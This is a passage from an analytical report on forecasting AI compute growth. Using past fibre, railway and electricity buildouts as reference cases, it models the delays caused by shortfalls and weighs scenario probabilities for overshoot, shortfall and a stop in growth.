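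These numbers point to a shortage rather than a glut, but they are less reliable than they look. A token from a small model takes far less compute than one from a large model, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Google's count rises whenever Google adds AI summaries to more searches, even if users didn't want them. Epoch AI also left out improvements in the models, which let small models do work that previously needed large ones. The fibre builders wrongly applied one company's growth rate to an entire industry, and a forecaster who projected tenfold token growth to 2030 could make the same mistake.

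So far, though, forecasts of AI use have been too low. In 2023 the consulting firm Tirias Research expected the world to use 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024. It now puts the figure at 667 trillion, about 33 times its forecast, according to the investment site I/O Fund. The growth may come from a fairly small group of heavy users. A survey that 龙 cites found that 12.6% of people used AI every day in mid-2026, only two percentage points more than a year earlier.

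Revenue is less certain than use. Goldman Sachs estimates that the hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to Sina Finance's *高盛：美国五大超大规模云服务商将在2027年将人工智能基础设施支出提高54%* (2026). For scale, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July.

AI's lack of idle capacity is the best supported of its supposed differences from fibre. It is a good reason not to use the 0.0006 figure for Internet traffic as a guide to AI demand. But the record on cancellations and delays still applies to AI, because they occurred in buildouts with strong demand as well as weak.

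### Half the compute, or half the growth?

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI developer's compute to triple every year for four years, to 81 times its starting level. If the developer has only half that amount after four years, its compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it needs another nine months to reach 81 times.

Now suppose that compute triples each year for two years and then grows only 1.2-fold a year. It reaches 9 times its starting level in year two and 13 times in year four, so r is 0.16. It doesn't reach 81 times its starting level until year 14, ten years late.

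Both results follow from one formula:

delay in years = ln(1/r) ÷ g

Here r is the ratio in the target year, and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor after that. In the first case the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 2.52 = 0.75 years. In the second it is ln(1/0.16) ÷ ln 1.2, or about ten years. The later growth rate usually matters more than the size of the shortfall:

| r in the target year | Compute then grows 3-fold a year | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
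|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 months late | 4 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months late | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 0.25 | 15 months late | 2 years | 7.6 years |

An immediate drop from 3-fold to 1.2-fold growth would be a severe shock. When a developer's stock of chips triples in a year, that year's purchases make up two thirds of the stock at the end of the year. For the stock to grow by 20% the next year, purchases would have to fall by 70%, before allowing for old chips that need replacing. If the developer instead kept buying the same amount of computing power each year, its stock would still grow by 67% in the first year and 40% in the second.

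Better algorithms can shorten these delays. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Rounding that to threefold, the developer would expect about 6,600 times (81 × 81) as much effective compute after four years. If algorithms keep that pace even when compute grows more slowly, halving the compute delays this milestone by four months instead of nine, and the fall to 1.2-fold growth delays it by about 17 months instead of ten years.

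If algorithms depend on experimental compute instead, then in the simplest version both grow threefold a year before the slowdown and 1.2-fold a year after it, and the delay is again ten years. In this example, the two positions on whether research labour can replace compute therefore give delays more than eight years apart. Any plausible correction to the number of chips would change the delay far less.

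### Three branches

It is better to give a stop in growth its own probability, because a single discount cannot represent both a stop and a modest shortfall. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of past r values lie between 0.4 and 2, a fivefold range. With ρ at 0.6, the range for a new projection should be 5^0.8, or about 3.6-fold. Around the corrected figure for announced plans, that is 35 to 126 times today's compute. The example above, in which growth stops, gives 13 times, well below that range. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, which can leave a stop out of their forecasts.

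Before assigning probabilities, a forecaster should check whether anyone could pay for the projected compute. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, tripling the world's compute every year means doubling spending every year. Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* starts from $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, and four doublings would take that to more than $12 trillion in 2030. The report's baseline for 2030 is $1.6 trillion, which would raise the world's stock of AI compute only about fifteenfold. For a developer with 12% of the world's compute today to grow 81-fold, the result of four years of tripling, it would need about 65% of that larger stock. One company might conceivably reach that share, but two could not both do so because their shares would add up to more than 100%.

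The Goldman baseline from March 2026, in which AI capex grows by 32% in 2027, may be too low. By November, Goldman expected worldwide AI investment to grow by 64% in 2027, from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

The forecast below concerns one such fast-growing developer. Its probabilities are assumptions, and every date within a branch is equally likely.

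| Branch | Yearly growth in compute | When compute reaches 81 times | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 3 to 3.8-fold | Year 3.3 to 4 | 20% |
| Modest shortfall | 2.2 to 3-fold | Year 4 to 5.5 | 60% |
| Stop in growth | 3-fold for two years, then 1.13 to 1.44-fold | Year 8 to 20 | 20% |

The shortfall gets the most weight because completion and timing errors usually reduce capacity, and because the projected buildout would cost so much. Capacity would overshoot the projection only if capex forecasts were again far too low, as Dell'Oro's five-year forecast was. Construction collapsed after the railway, nuclear and fibre booms, but a collapse would count in this forecast only if it happened within about two years, so it gets a lower probability than it would based on those cases alone.

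The next table shows what happens if the probabilities change.

| Overshoot / shortfall / stop | Median date | 90th percentile | Chance of being over five years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 70% / 5% | Year 4.5 | Year 5.4 | 5% |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | Year 4.8 | Year 14 | 18% |
| 15% / 45% / 40% | Year 5.2 | Year 17 | 37% |

Raising the probability of a stop from 5% to 40% moves the median by less than eight months but the 90th percentile by almost twelve years. Two forecasters who disagree sharply about the chance of a long delay could therefore give similar median dates, and publishing only the medians would hide their disagreement.

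With steady threefold progress in algorithms, the middle row's median for the equivalent effective-compute milestone is year 4.3, and its 90th percentile is year 5.4 instead of year 14. Forecasters therefore need to plan for the late tail mainly if they believe that algorithmic progress requires more chips.

### Three objections

Flyvbjerg had 172 completed roads in one of his reference classes, while this report has only about seven major buildout episodes: two railway booms, three periods of electricity forecasting, fibre and cloud computing. Construction collapsed after perhaps three of them. Even if all seven were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a collapse would run from 10% to 82%. Kahneman and Tversky say that sparse data cannot give reliable estimates of extreme outcomes.

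This objection is correct, and it rules out any precise discount. But it does not justify leaving the projection unchanged. A forecaster who ignores the record is in effect assuming that the chance of a collapse is near zero, and the seven cases support that even less than they support a precise discount. The record is compatible with the 20% in the example, but also with 40%. Estimates of completion rates have a better basis, because the Federal Reserve researchers followed many separate data centre projects.

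Others object that the recent errors have all been underestimates. The analysts' three forecasts were too low, and Dell'Oro has since raised its own. In early 2025 it expected worldwide data centre capex to reach $1 trillion in 2029, but a year later it expected this in 2026, Network World (2026) reports. Beth Kindig, an analyst at I/O Fund, called the early estimates for 2026 "laughably low" and thinks those for the coming year are still too low, according to Dow Jones.

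That is a good reason to raise a projection that relies on analysts' estimates. If the Goldman baseline were too low by a factor of 1.4 in every year from 2027, the world's compute would grow about twentyfold by 2030 instead of fifteenfold, and milestones would arrive about five months sooner. Part of the extra money would go to higher prices, so the true gain would probably be smaller. The track record is no reason to raise a projection that already assumes threefold growth, because its forecaster has not made the analysts' mistake. All the recent errors also come from a single boom.

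The last objection is that a forecast of a buildout can help cause it. When Goldman raises its capex forecast, shares in the suppliers tend to rise, which makes it cheaper for them to expand. Nvidia's financing lets customers buy chips they might not otherwise afford. Alderson adds that each company overbuilds because building too little risks losing customers to rivals, while building too much wastes some money. Railway traffic takers and telecoms executives could likewise influence the events they predicted.

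A forecast that raises money can get the predicted capacity built without bringing in the predicted revenue, as the fibre companies found. Enthusiasm is therefore a reason to trust a capacity forecast for the next year or two, when companies have already ordered the equipment, but also to consider a later halt in building more likely if revenue is falling behind. To discourage promoters from inflating forecasts, Flyvbjerg proposes making them bear the risk and having independent reviewers check the figures. For AI compute, satellite images of building sites and records of chip shipments offer a partial check, since neither depends on what the builders expect to earn.
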